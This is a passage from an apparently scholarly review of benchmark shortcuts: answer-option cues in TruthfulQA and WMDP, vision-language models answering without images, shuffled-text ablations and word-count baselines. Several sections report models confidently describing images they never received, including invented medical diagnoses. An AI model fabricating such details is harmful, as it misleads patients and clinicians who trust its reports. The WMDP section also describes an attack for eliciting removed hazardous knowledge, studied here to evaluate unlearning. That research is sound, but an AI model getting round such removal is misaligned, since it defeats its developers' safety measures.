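Repairs to benchmarks often introduced such faults. MMLU-Pro used a language model to raise the number of options from four to ten, which makes guessing harder. According to the tool, the share of items in which an option marked wrong is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible options rose from 7% to 17%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", and one of the added options marked wrong is "does not change".

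Fewer items in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag have several correct answers (4% vs. 18%), but more have grammatical mismatches between question and options (79% vs. 68%). When the researchers asked three language models to repair TruthfulQA items, 56% to 68% of the rewritten items contained a new error. These percentages come from the tool's judges, which are less reliable on writing errors than on shortcuts, so small differences may not be meaningful.

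### TruthfulQA and WMDP

Shortcuts matter more when a benchmark is supposed to measure safety. TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version gives one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, several of which may paraphrase each other. Suppose three options paraphrase the claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and a fourth is that goldfish can remember things for months. Only one option can be correct, so the three that mean the same thing must all be wrong. The answer about months is also the odd one out, so a model can find it without knowing anything about goldfish.

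After an outside analysis found these shortcuts, the benchmark's designers released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, described in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025). Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and the designers inferred that the models had not exploited the extra options much. This inference is weak because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Even if it used the paraphrases to get 40% of the unknown items right instead of 20%, it would score 76% on the old version, still below its 80% on the new one.

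The trained classifier's 83% score indicates that the new version has its own cues. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The true answers also tend to be longer and more hedged.

Researchers use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to dangerous weapons, to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model or removed it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. It also tested a small Gemma model without the question text, using 172 questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. The model still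 got 39 of them right in every order. A model that has lost the dangerous knowledge could therefore score well above chance, which would make the removal look less effective than it was.

*Deep Ignorance* describes language models trained on data from which the researchers had filtered documents about biological threats. To test them, the researchers dropped every WMDP biology question that three other models could guess from the options, which left 868 of 1,273. They also built a version of 1,076 questions that shows no options and measures which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored as follows:

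| WMDP biology questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 72.4% |
| Guessable from the options | 89.1% |
| Not guessable from the options | 64.6% |
| No options shown | 46.3% |

Neither replacement measures knowledge reliably. The three models may have guessed some answers because the facts were well known, so the remaining questions are probably harder for other reasons too. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, scores based on the probability of each answer agreed only slightly better than chance with whether the model's written answers were correct (π = 0.07).

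Still, the choice of test can change a conclusion about safety. *Deep Ignorance* tested an attack that alters its filtered models' internal signals to bring out hidden knowledge. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when the models saw no answer options. The paper suggests that the attack may have taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests instead of recovering knowledge about biological threats.

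*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a similar hint in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy (52%) and in 1 of the other 7 (14%). This is weak evidence because there are so few questions. Some answers were also easy to guess from the question's wording. For example, one question asks for the purpose of a software setting called "max_len", and the answer is that it sets a maximum length. A choices-only test would miss that cue because it removes the question.

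## Removing the image

The 2015 paper that introduced VQA also reported scores for models that received only the question, and such blind tests have remained a standard check on visual benchmarks. Brown and colleagues recount that on Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark from the same period, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also received the picture. Those early networks got much of their knowledge from the benchmark's own training questions. A current vision-language model contains a language model trained on a large part of the web, so it starts a blind test with a great deal of general knowledge, and its training data may already have included the benchmark's public questions.

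### The Mirage experiments

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues published tests of four leading models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three general benchmarks, two of them based on video, and three medical ones. Each model received the same questions and instructions with and without the images or video frames. The models were not told when anything was missing. Without the images or frames, they kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

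This ratio gives credit for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 80% with the images and guesses at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, had four options per question in this experiment. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without them. It kept 63% of its score, but only 45% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing can change the ratio much more than this. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), the correction lowers the ratios for two benchmarks from 0.83 to 0.27 and from 0.85 to 0.66.

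Still, 45% is a lot for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had begun by discarding questions that text-only models could answer.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the additional accuracy gained with them. Some of their counts conflict with this. Later in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro answers 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. Its score with images was 68.8%, so the images added about 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

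The word "mirage" refers to the models' descriptions of images they never received. Asadi and colleagues asked the models 200 questions about images that they did not supply, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. On average, the models described visual details in over 60% of their answers without expressing doubt or noting that there was no image. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. For each of several kinds of medical image, the researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a missing image. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer.

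A model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it used the image. Even when a model is given an image, a single answer doesn't show whether the image contributed to it, so *Mirage Probes* (2026), which tries to detect mirages from a model's internal signals, has to label its examples by comparing answers given with and without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also ran a test with retraining on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test questions in pretraining.

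The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as those in the test. Still, the result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without any ability to read an X-ray, and that fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set could raise a model's score a great deal without making it better at radiology. The result doesn't show how much the leading models relied on patterns in the questions.

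Asadi and colleagues say that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from successful inference without it. They do not say that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They had not identified the internal mechanism behind mirages, and they describe their account of it as inferential.

### Guessing and unprompted blind answering

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with their own, using GPT-5.1. In the unprompted condition, they attached no image but kept a medical benchmark's instruction to answer "based on the provided medical image". In the guessing condition, they added a notice that the image was missing and asked for a best guess with a reason.

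When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did better without this notice in 23, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues think that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, and picks up subtler patterns when it behaves as if it had an image. There are simpler possible explanations, since the notice also asked for a written reason, and a model told that the image is missing may decline to answer more often. The comparison covers only one model.

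Results without the image depend on the prompt, and even small changes in wording can affect them. A designer who screens questions by telling a model to guess may keep some that the same model would answer correctly without the image under ordinary instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical benchmarks rose when the prompt named the benchmark, perhaps because the name helped the model retrieve patterns from public copies of the questions. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made most models more likely to describe evidence that wasn't there.

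Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute models' tendency to answer when the image is missing or wrong to their training. The training penalty for ignoring images equals the information that the image adds once the question is known, so it is small if most answers are predictable from the question. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so models don't learn to decline them.

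They then fine-tuned ten models on questions paired with blank and unrelated images, where the correct response was to decline. The training reduced how often the models answered as if the invalid image supported the question, from 45% to 88% of cases before to 3% to 18% after. But the models also declined some questions with the right image, in 3.5% to 25% of cases over four training runs of one model. A model trained this way would do badly in a blind test even on a benchmark whose questions give the answers away, because it would seldom try to answer.

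Models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer when the image is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) counted explicit refusals after removing the images from a test that requires combining several views of a scene. Three models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, never refused. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, Gemma's score on the spatial questions without images must be very low, even if it could have guessed many of the answers.

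The required answer format has similar effects. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) asked models to choose between A and B, but without the images GPT-4o mostly gave neither answer. Its score was 65.6 points higher with images than without, and the paper attributes part of this difference to the invalid replies. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested a model on sorting tissue images into nine classes. With one format, accuracy was at chance (11.1%) whether a plain grey picture or random noise replaced the image. With another, noise again gave 11.1%, but the grey picture gave 0% because the model stopped answering. Someone who tested that format with only the grey picture might have concluded that the model did worse than guessing.

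### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues' audit, the Test-set Stress-Test, looks for patterns that a blind test of a finished model can miss. Many visual benchmarks come without training questions, so the audit trains on the test itself:

1. Remove the images, keep the questions and answer options, and divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts together with their correct answers.
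3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Start again with the original model and hold out a different part, until every question has a score.
5. Compare the average with the same model's zero-shot score, meaning its score before any of this fine-tuning.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the answer is to the correct value. The difference between the two averages estimates how much a text-only model can learn from patterns in the benchmark, as opposed to what it already knew.

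| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (filtered to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

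The two benchmarks with large gains build their questions from templates. On MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro derives, fine-tuning produced almost no gain, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. As further evidence, they note that blind scores on MMMU rise when the same vision system is paired with a larger language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat. A model that had memorised MMMU's public questions would produce the same pattern, so some of this knowledge may be memorised answers.

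MMStar serves as a control. Its designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image, so few shortcuts should remain. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, where guessing scores about 25, and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. The two benchmarks would therefore have looked equally safe in an ordinary blind test. Fine-tuning raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The smaller gain on MMStar also shows that the procedure doesn't produce a large gain on every benchmark.

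The gains are approximate. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points. On MMMU, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 5.4 points even though the average probability of the correct option did not rise. A stronger text-only model might gain more. Some of the gain could come from learning about particular scenes, because questions about the same scene can end up in different parts. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions on a scene together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

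A model under evaluation has not normally studied the test's own answers, but it may have trained on questions from the same source. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the video it rose by 18.8, from 25.9 to 44.7. A developer who looked only at the first figure would probably have reported a large improvement in spatial understanding. (Their filtered version of the benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, removes many of the questions responsible.)

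### Medical benchmarks in 2026

Newer models can still solve about half of the MMMU questions without the images. *MMGist* (2026) gave the questions to five small models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight attempts per question, and put the share solvable from text alone at 51.2%. Results in medicine vary more, both between benchmarks and between models on the same benchmark.

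*PathoJev* (2026) presents two models that answer questions about tissue slides. With the images, the version with 9 billion parameters scored 94.6% on PathVQA and the version with 27 billion scored 95.1%. Without them, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. So the text of PathVQA contains enough for a model to get most answers right, though evidently not every model can use it. On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, removing the images lowered the smaller model's score by 35.5 points.

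A single benchmark can also mix questions that need the image with others that don't. *SurgCheck* (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions about surgical images, then evaluated it without the images. The model's score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on identifying the surgeon's action, and from 52.6 to 47.8 on identifying the target of that action. Questions about spatial relations, however, depended on the images. *SurgCheck* concludes that linguistic shortcuts largely drove the model's original answers on actions and targets. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the model may have used the images when it had them and relied on linguistic shortcuts only when it didn't.

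*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model scored 55.3% on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays, compared with 52.0% for answering "no" every time. Although this advantage is small, the paper also scores models on only the 1,976 questions that require the image. ReXVQA also tests chest X-ray reading, so the subject alone doesn't make a benchmark easy to answer without the image.

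Two studies of medical exam questions measure more than the overall fall in accuracy. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) withheld either the image or the question text, keeping the answer options, and found that models generally did better without the image than without the text. They also beat chance from the answer options alone. *JMed48k* (2026) sorts a model's results on 2,579 Japanese exam questions into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. The overall fall in accuracy is the share of questions in the second group minus the share in the third, so it can be close to zero even when removing the image changes many answers from right to wrong and nearly as many from wrong to right.

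### Blind scores near chance

On several recent benchmarks, models score only slightly above chance without the visual input. For *SAW-BENCH*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 786 videos with camera glasses and asked where the wearer was, what route they had taken and how to get back. GPT-5.2 answered 31.3% of the questions correctly without the video, compared with 27.5% for guessing and 29.6% for always choosing the most common answer. The best model with the video, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.9%, and people scored 91.6%. Answering without the video did work a little on some tasks. On questions about the shape of the route, GPT-5.2 scored 36.6%, nine points higher than always choosing the most common answer.

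SAW-BENCH seems largely free of text shortcuts, but a low score without the video is informative only if the model does well with it. Two-fifths of the questions ask for the relative direction of the start and end points. GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% on these without the video and 25.8% with it, and guessing would score 25.9%. Removing the video doesn't show whether the model uses it on these questions, because the model can't do the task even with the video.

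*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a more extreme case. With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the exam's 85 problems without the images, so the text cannot have helped much. With the images, it solved 2 at the same setting and 9 at the highest. People averaged 96.1%.

*Beyond Correct Answers* uses the same question with pairs of images that have opposite answers, which guarantees a score of 50% without the images. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments are similar. Four models that followed the answer format scored exactly 50% without an image. Text shortcuts could not help any of them, but only three clearly used the images. Adding the images raised those three models' scores by about 30 to 36 points, while the fourth, a LLaVA model, gained only 3.7 points, which was within the margin of error.

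Most benchmarks fall between these and PathVQA. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 scientific questions. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without, and only 9.2% of the blind replies noted that an image was missing. The strongest models may now gain little from luck on hard open-ended tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three blind attempts, but only 4 all three times.

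Even when every text-only model fails a benchmark, its images can still contain shortcuts. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests models on spatial relations using computer-generated scenes and true-or-false statements, balanced so that the wording gives no clue to the answer. In each scene, a simple feature of the 2D image, such as which object covers more pixels, suggests an answer that is right exactly half the time. On medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 got 96.0% right when this feature pointed to the correct answer and 61.0% when it pointed to the wrong one. Dan cautions that some of the misleading scenes are also harder for other reasons, such as one object hiding another.

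### Willingness to answer and the gain from the image

If models readily answer a benchmark's questions without the images, it is tempting to conclude that the images matter little. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout, along with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They recorded how often each model gave a real answer without the image, instead of an empty reply or an acknowledgement that the image was missing. They then measured how much its accuracy rose with the image. These are the averages over the five models:

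| Benchmark | Main format | Answered without image | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Open-ended | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA | Open-ended | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| InfographicVQA | Open-ended | 61% | 34% | 88% |
| VQA-RAD, chest X-rays | Yes/no and open-ended | 48% | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA | Yes/no and open-ended | 49% | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA | Multiple choice | 75% | 61% | 74% |
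| Video-MMMU | Multiple choice | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | Multiple choice | 73% | 6% | 10% |
| MicroVQA | Multiple choice | 86% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Multiple choice | 80% | 41% | 43% |

Across all 50 combinations of model and benchmark, the more often a model answered without the image, the less it tended to gain from having it (a correlation of −0.41). The correlation was close to zero within the multiple-choice questions (−0.07) and within the open-ended questions (−0.05). It was −0.48 for yes/no questions, but that figure is based on only ten combinations.

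The overall link therefore comes mainly from differences between formats. A model needs the scan to read a number off a scanned invoice, and these models often responded that they needed it. When given a list of options, models tend to choose one whether or not the image would have helped. Within multiple-choice benchmarks, how often a model answers without the image does not indicate how much the image would improve its accuracy.

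Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the averages. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the blind questions and 38% of those with images, so its results come from a small and unrepresentative set. Without GPT-5.5, the overall correlation was −0.69. The experiment also cut off long answers, which may explain why MMMU-Pro scores were no better than guessing even with the images.

The gain from the image also depends on the model. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions, these five models gained about one point on average from the images. On the same benchmark, Asadi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and 77.8%. The settings differed, but such a large difference in gains suggests that the images contain important information that weaker models fail to extract. A designer who had tested only the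 five models might have concluded that the benchmark tests only text.

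## Reducing text to word lists and shorter contexts

Hypothesis-only and blind tests withhold a whole component of each item. Two other ablations keep part of every text. One keeps the words but discards their order, to measure how much of a score depends on vocabulary alone. The other removes text that the model should need to connect with the rest, such as one of two paragraphs or the program around a piece of code.

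Consider the sentence "The nurse thanked the doctor because the doctor stayed." The simplest way to discard its order is to shuffle it. A count vector goes further and records only how often each word occurs. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. A common version is:

TF-IDF(w) = count(w) × log₁₀(N / n_w)

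Here N is the number of documents in a collection and n_w is the number that contain the word w. If "the" occurs in all 1,000 documents of a collection, "because" and "stayed" in 100 each, and the other words in 10 each, the weights are 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Form | Result | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text | doctor the because the thanked stayed nurse the doctor | Every word and repetition, plus a few neighbouring pairs by accident |
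| Count vector | the 3, doctor 2, nurse 1, thanked 1, because 1, stayed 1 | Every word and repetition |
| TF-IDF vector | doctor 4, nurse 2, thanked 2, because 1, stayed 1, the 0 | Counts, tilted towards the distinctive words |
| Words used more than once | the, doctor | Only which words recur |

"The nurse thanked the doctor because the doctor stayed" and "The doctor thanked the nurse because the doctor stayed" have the same word counts. A classifier given only these counts must give both sentences the same answer, so if their correct labels differ, it can get at most one right.

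Shuffled text contains no more information than word counts, but a language model can process it without retraining and may infer the original order. Given "cat", "mouse" and "chased", most readers would guess, usually correctly, that the cat did the chasing. A model could do the same, so a high score on shuffled text doesn't show that it ignores word order.

### Shuffled sentences

The best-known shuffling tests date from 2020 and 2021 and used models of the BERT family. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, took six yes/no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks on which models had recently overtaken people. For each model, they kept only items it had answered correctly and balanced the two answers, so that accuracy started at 100% and chance was 50%. They then shuffled one sentence per item. These are the averages for three finished models:

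| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does this text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| SST-2: is this film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| MRPC: do these sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| QQP: are these two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| RTE: does one text entail the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| CoLA: is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |

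Accuracy on CoLA fell to about 50% because Pham and colleagues scored the models' answers on shuffled sentences against the original labels, half of which were "grammatical". The models correctly called nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical. A reader who judged every shuffled sentence correctly would also have scored about 50%, so the drop does not mean that the models lost information they needed.

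A similar problem affects the duplicate questions. Shuffling one of two non-duplicate questions won't make them duplicates, so half the original answers remain right. Pham and colleagues expected a model that understands language to label the other half as non-duplicates too. One of their shuffled questions reads "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" A person could reasonably reject this as nonsense or recognise it as a question about smoking and lung cancer. The models' 83% is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to understand language than it seems.

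The noun swaps are stronger evidence, because the result is still a sentence. The question in one QNLI item is how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the accompanying text gives the dates. When Pham and colleagues changed the question to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, a model still classified the text as answering it, with 0.99 confidence. The model seems to have matched words between the question and the text. Pham and colleagues found 15 of the model's 144 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) that did this matching. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

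A single word is often enough to tell whether a film review is positive or negative. Pham and colleagues used an attribution method to find the word that contributed most to each prediction, then looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that the most important word alone would give the right label for at least 60% of the reviews.

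*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled both texts of each natural language inference item in up to 100 different ways. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the intact MultiNLI items correctly. For 98.7% of items, at least one shuffled version got the correct label. The second figure gives very little information, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The metric also requires knowing the correct label in advance.

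When RoBERTa had labelled the intact item correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. This puts its overall accuracy on shuffled text at roughly two-thirds, compared with 33% for guessing. Its labels depended partly on word order, since a model that ignored order would have given every version of an item the same label. An older network, InferSent, came closer to ignoring order, keeping the same label for 84.2% of shuffled versions.

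Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts in the task to label 200 shuffled items. The experts got 58.1% and 37.8% right. The researchers contrasted these scores with RoBERTa's performance, but they had chosen only shuffled items that RoBERTa labelled correctly, which guaranteed it a score of 100%. The comparison shows that these items were hard for people, but it exaggerates the model's advantage.

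A model's handling of scrambled text can change a great deal with little change in its benchmark score, which limits what any of these results show about ordinary text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. Its accuracy on intact MultiNLI items hardly changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after), but the share of items with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Pham and colleagues got a similar result by first training models to spot sentences with two swapped words. On RTE, accuracy on shuffled items fell from 80.8% to 64.0%, while accuracy on intact items rose by a point.

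Later models also tolerate shuffling. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found this with scrambled written reasoning, although the models may only have had to find a number in the text.

### Training without word order

To test whether a task requires word order at all, researchers need to retrain the model without it. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed word order during training in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained several versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each one on the benchmark tasks. One version was pretrained on sentences with shuffled words but fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. Another had no information about word positions at any stage, so it always received each text as an unordered collection of words. They also fine-tuned a version that had no pretraining.

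| Task | Ordinary training | Shuffled pretraining | No position information | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 91.3% | about 91% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.1% | 77.6% | 62.2% |
| MultiNLI | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% | 56.6% |

PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, and the task is to determine whether the two sentences have the same meaning. Many pairs were made by swapping words, so vocabulary is little help, and the model without position information did no better than the one without pretraining. On QQP, where the task is to identify duplicate questions, the model without position information came within four points of the ordinary model. A researcher testing sensitivity to word order could therefore learn much more from PAWS than from QQP.

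However, the version without positions learned poorly. It scored below the version with no pretraining on MultiNLI, so its scores are a low estimate of how well a model can do with word counts alone. A better model without positions might do well on tasks where this one failed.

The model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored, on average, only 3.3 points below the ordinary one. Sinha, Jia and colleagues conclude that most of what these models gain from pretraining is knowledge of which words occur together. But this model saw correct word order during fine-tuning and could have learned to use it then. When the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested on ordinary sentences, accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks, including PAWS.

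The shuffled sentences also contained more order than intended. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) points out that the researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that the model reads. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together and in sequence, which gave the model a dependable signal about position. Even shuffling the pieces leaves some information about order, because sentence length is related to which words are likely. A clean word-count test needs a model that receives no position information, such as a classifier on count vectors.

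### Word counts in code

Word counts should be poor at detecting security flaws in software, since a flaw depends on what the program does. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers on detecting such flaws with machine learning and found that 88% gave the model one function (a named block of code) and asked whether it was vulnerable. They then trained an ordinary classifier on word counts alone and compared it with the best published systems on three popular datasets. Training took about 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below gives the F1 score for labelling every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

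| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts F1 | Always "vulnerable" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Risse and colleagues treat both BigVul and Devign as benchmarks where a classifier can score highly without code structure. The BigVul result is striking, but F1 is misleading on Devign. Nearly half of Devign's functions are labeled "vulnerable", and the word-count classifier's F1 is no better than that of always answering "vulnerable". Accuracy is more informative. The word-count classifier got 63.2% right, compared with 67.6% for the best system and about 52% for always answering "not vulnerable". It therefore achieved roughly 70% of the best system's gain over the most common answer on Devign, but almost none of it on DiverseVul.

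The way functions are labelled helps explain how a classifier could do so well on BigVul without understanding code. The datasets generally label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but programmers often change other functions at the same time. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 contained the flaw, and in BigVul only 39 of 100 did. A perfect detector that flagged only those 39% would have an F1 of about 0.56 against BigVul's labels, far below the published 0.96. Both the best system and the word-count classifier must be picking up something about which functions tend to change in a security fix.

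The items also lack information that even an expert would need. For example, one function divides by a number it receives from other parts of the program. The program crashes if any of them can pass it a zero, but there is no flaw if every caller checks for zero first. All 151 genuine flaws depended on something outside the function. Among 90 functions labelled safe, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make 82 vulnerable. The benchmark's designers had in effect already removed the information models were meant to use, yet the scores stayed high.

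Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the leading systems rely on word frequencies. The systems could use other cues, but they cannot be using the missing context.

### When counting words is enough

Word counts are a sensible way to identify what a document is about. An article about birds will contain the word "birds", which a librarian would also use to classify it. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a benchmark of 62,899 documents written by language models, and its main task is to assign each document to one of 21 Library of Congress subjects. A TF-IDF classifier scored 0.869 (F1 averaged over the subjects), and the best neural model scored 0.889. TF-IDF ranked third among 25 configurations and came first at identifying a document's register, such as casual or technical.

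A strong TF-IDF score on this task does not by itself indicate a flaw. SHELF's documents could still reveal their subjects more often than real ones do, so Bommarito compared them with passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of human-written books. In the first 200 words, 19.1% of SHELF's documents contained the exact name of their subject, compared with 6.1% of the Gutenberg passages. The difference probably comes partly from the writing instructions, which gave the models the exact topic terms. Telling a model not to use those terms as labels reduced the share of documents that repeated them from 82.2% to 4.4% for one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another.

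Bommarito then deleted every label-related word, which lowered scores by about 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg. Deleting the same number of random words from the same documents made almost no difference, so shortening the texts did not cause the drops. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the deletion removed about nine words per document from SHELF and two from Gutenberg. Still, the models kept most of their scores on both collections, and their ranking hardly changed.

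Many kinds of harmful text also have a distinctive vocabulary. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On held-out text from the same sources as its training data, its average F1 was 0.911, compared with 0.868 for a simple TF-IDF classifier. The TF-IDF classifier used word pairs and short strings of characters as well as single words, so it kept a little local order but not the structure of whole sentences.

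On a separately built set of 520 adversarial prompts, both classifiers did much worse, with the neural model scoring 0.496 and TF-IDF 0.462. Górski and colleagues conclude that the neural model's advantage on unfamiliar text is modest. That comparison is fragile because nearly all the prompts belong to the crime category and one other category has only a handful of positive examples, yet each category counts equally in the average. The neural model's score also rose to 0.699 when the researchers adjusted its settings on part of the new set, which they didn't do for TF-IDF. The neural model may therefore have learned more than its 3.4-point lead suggests.

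Whether word counts are a shortcut depends on the category. A swear word is usually enough to make a text vulgar under the definitions in *Baszta*, whoever it refers to, so word counts are a fair way to find vulgar texts. They are a shortcut for finding hateful ones, because hate requires hostility towards a person or group. The same swear word can occur in a hateful post, a complaint about the weather, or a victim's report of abuse.

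For the same reason, a large drop after ablation does not always mean that a dataset is good. In *Trawling for Trolling*, Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) sorted online posts into five classes, including profanity, trolling and hate speech. Ablating the posts lowered BERT's F1 of 0.73 by an average of 0.27, and they inferred that the dataset was largely free of artifacts. But BERT still reached an F1 of about 0.46 on the ablated posts, and some of the removed words may have been the ones that made a post profane.

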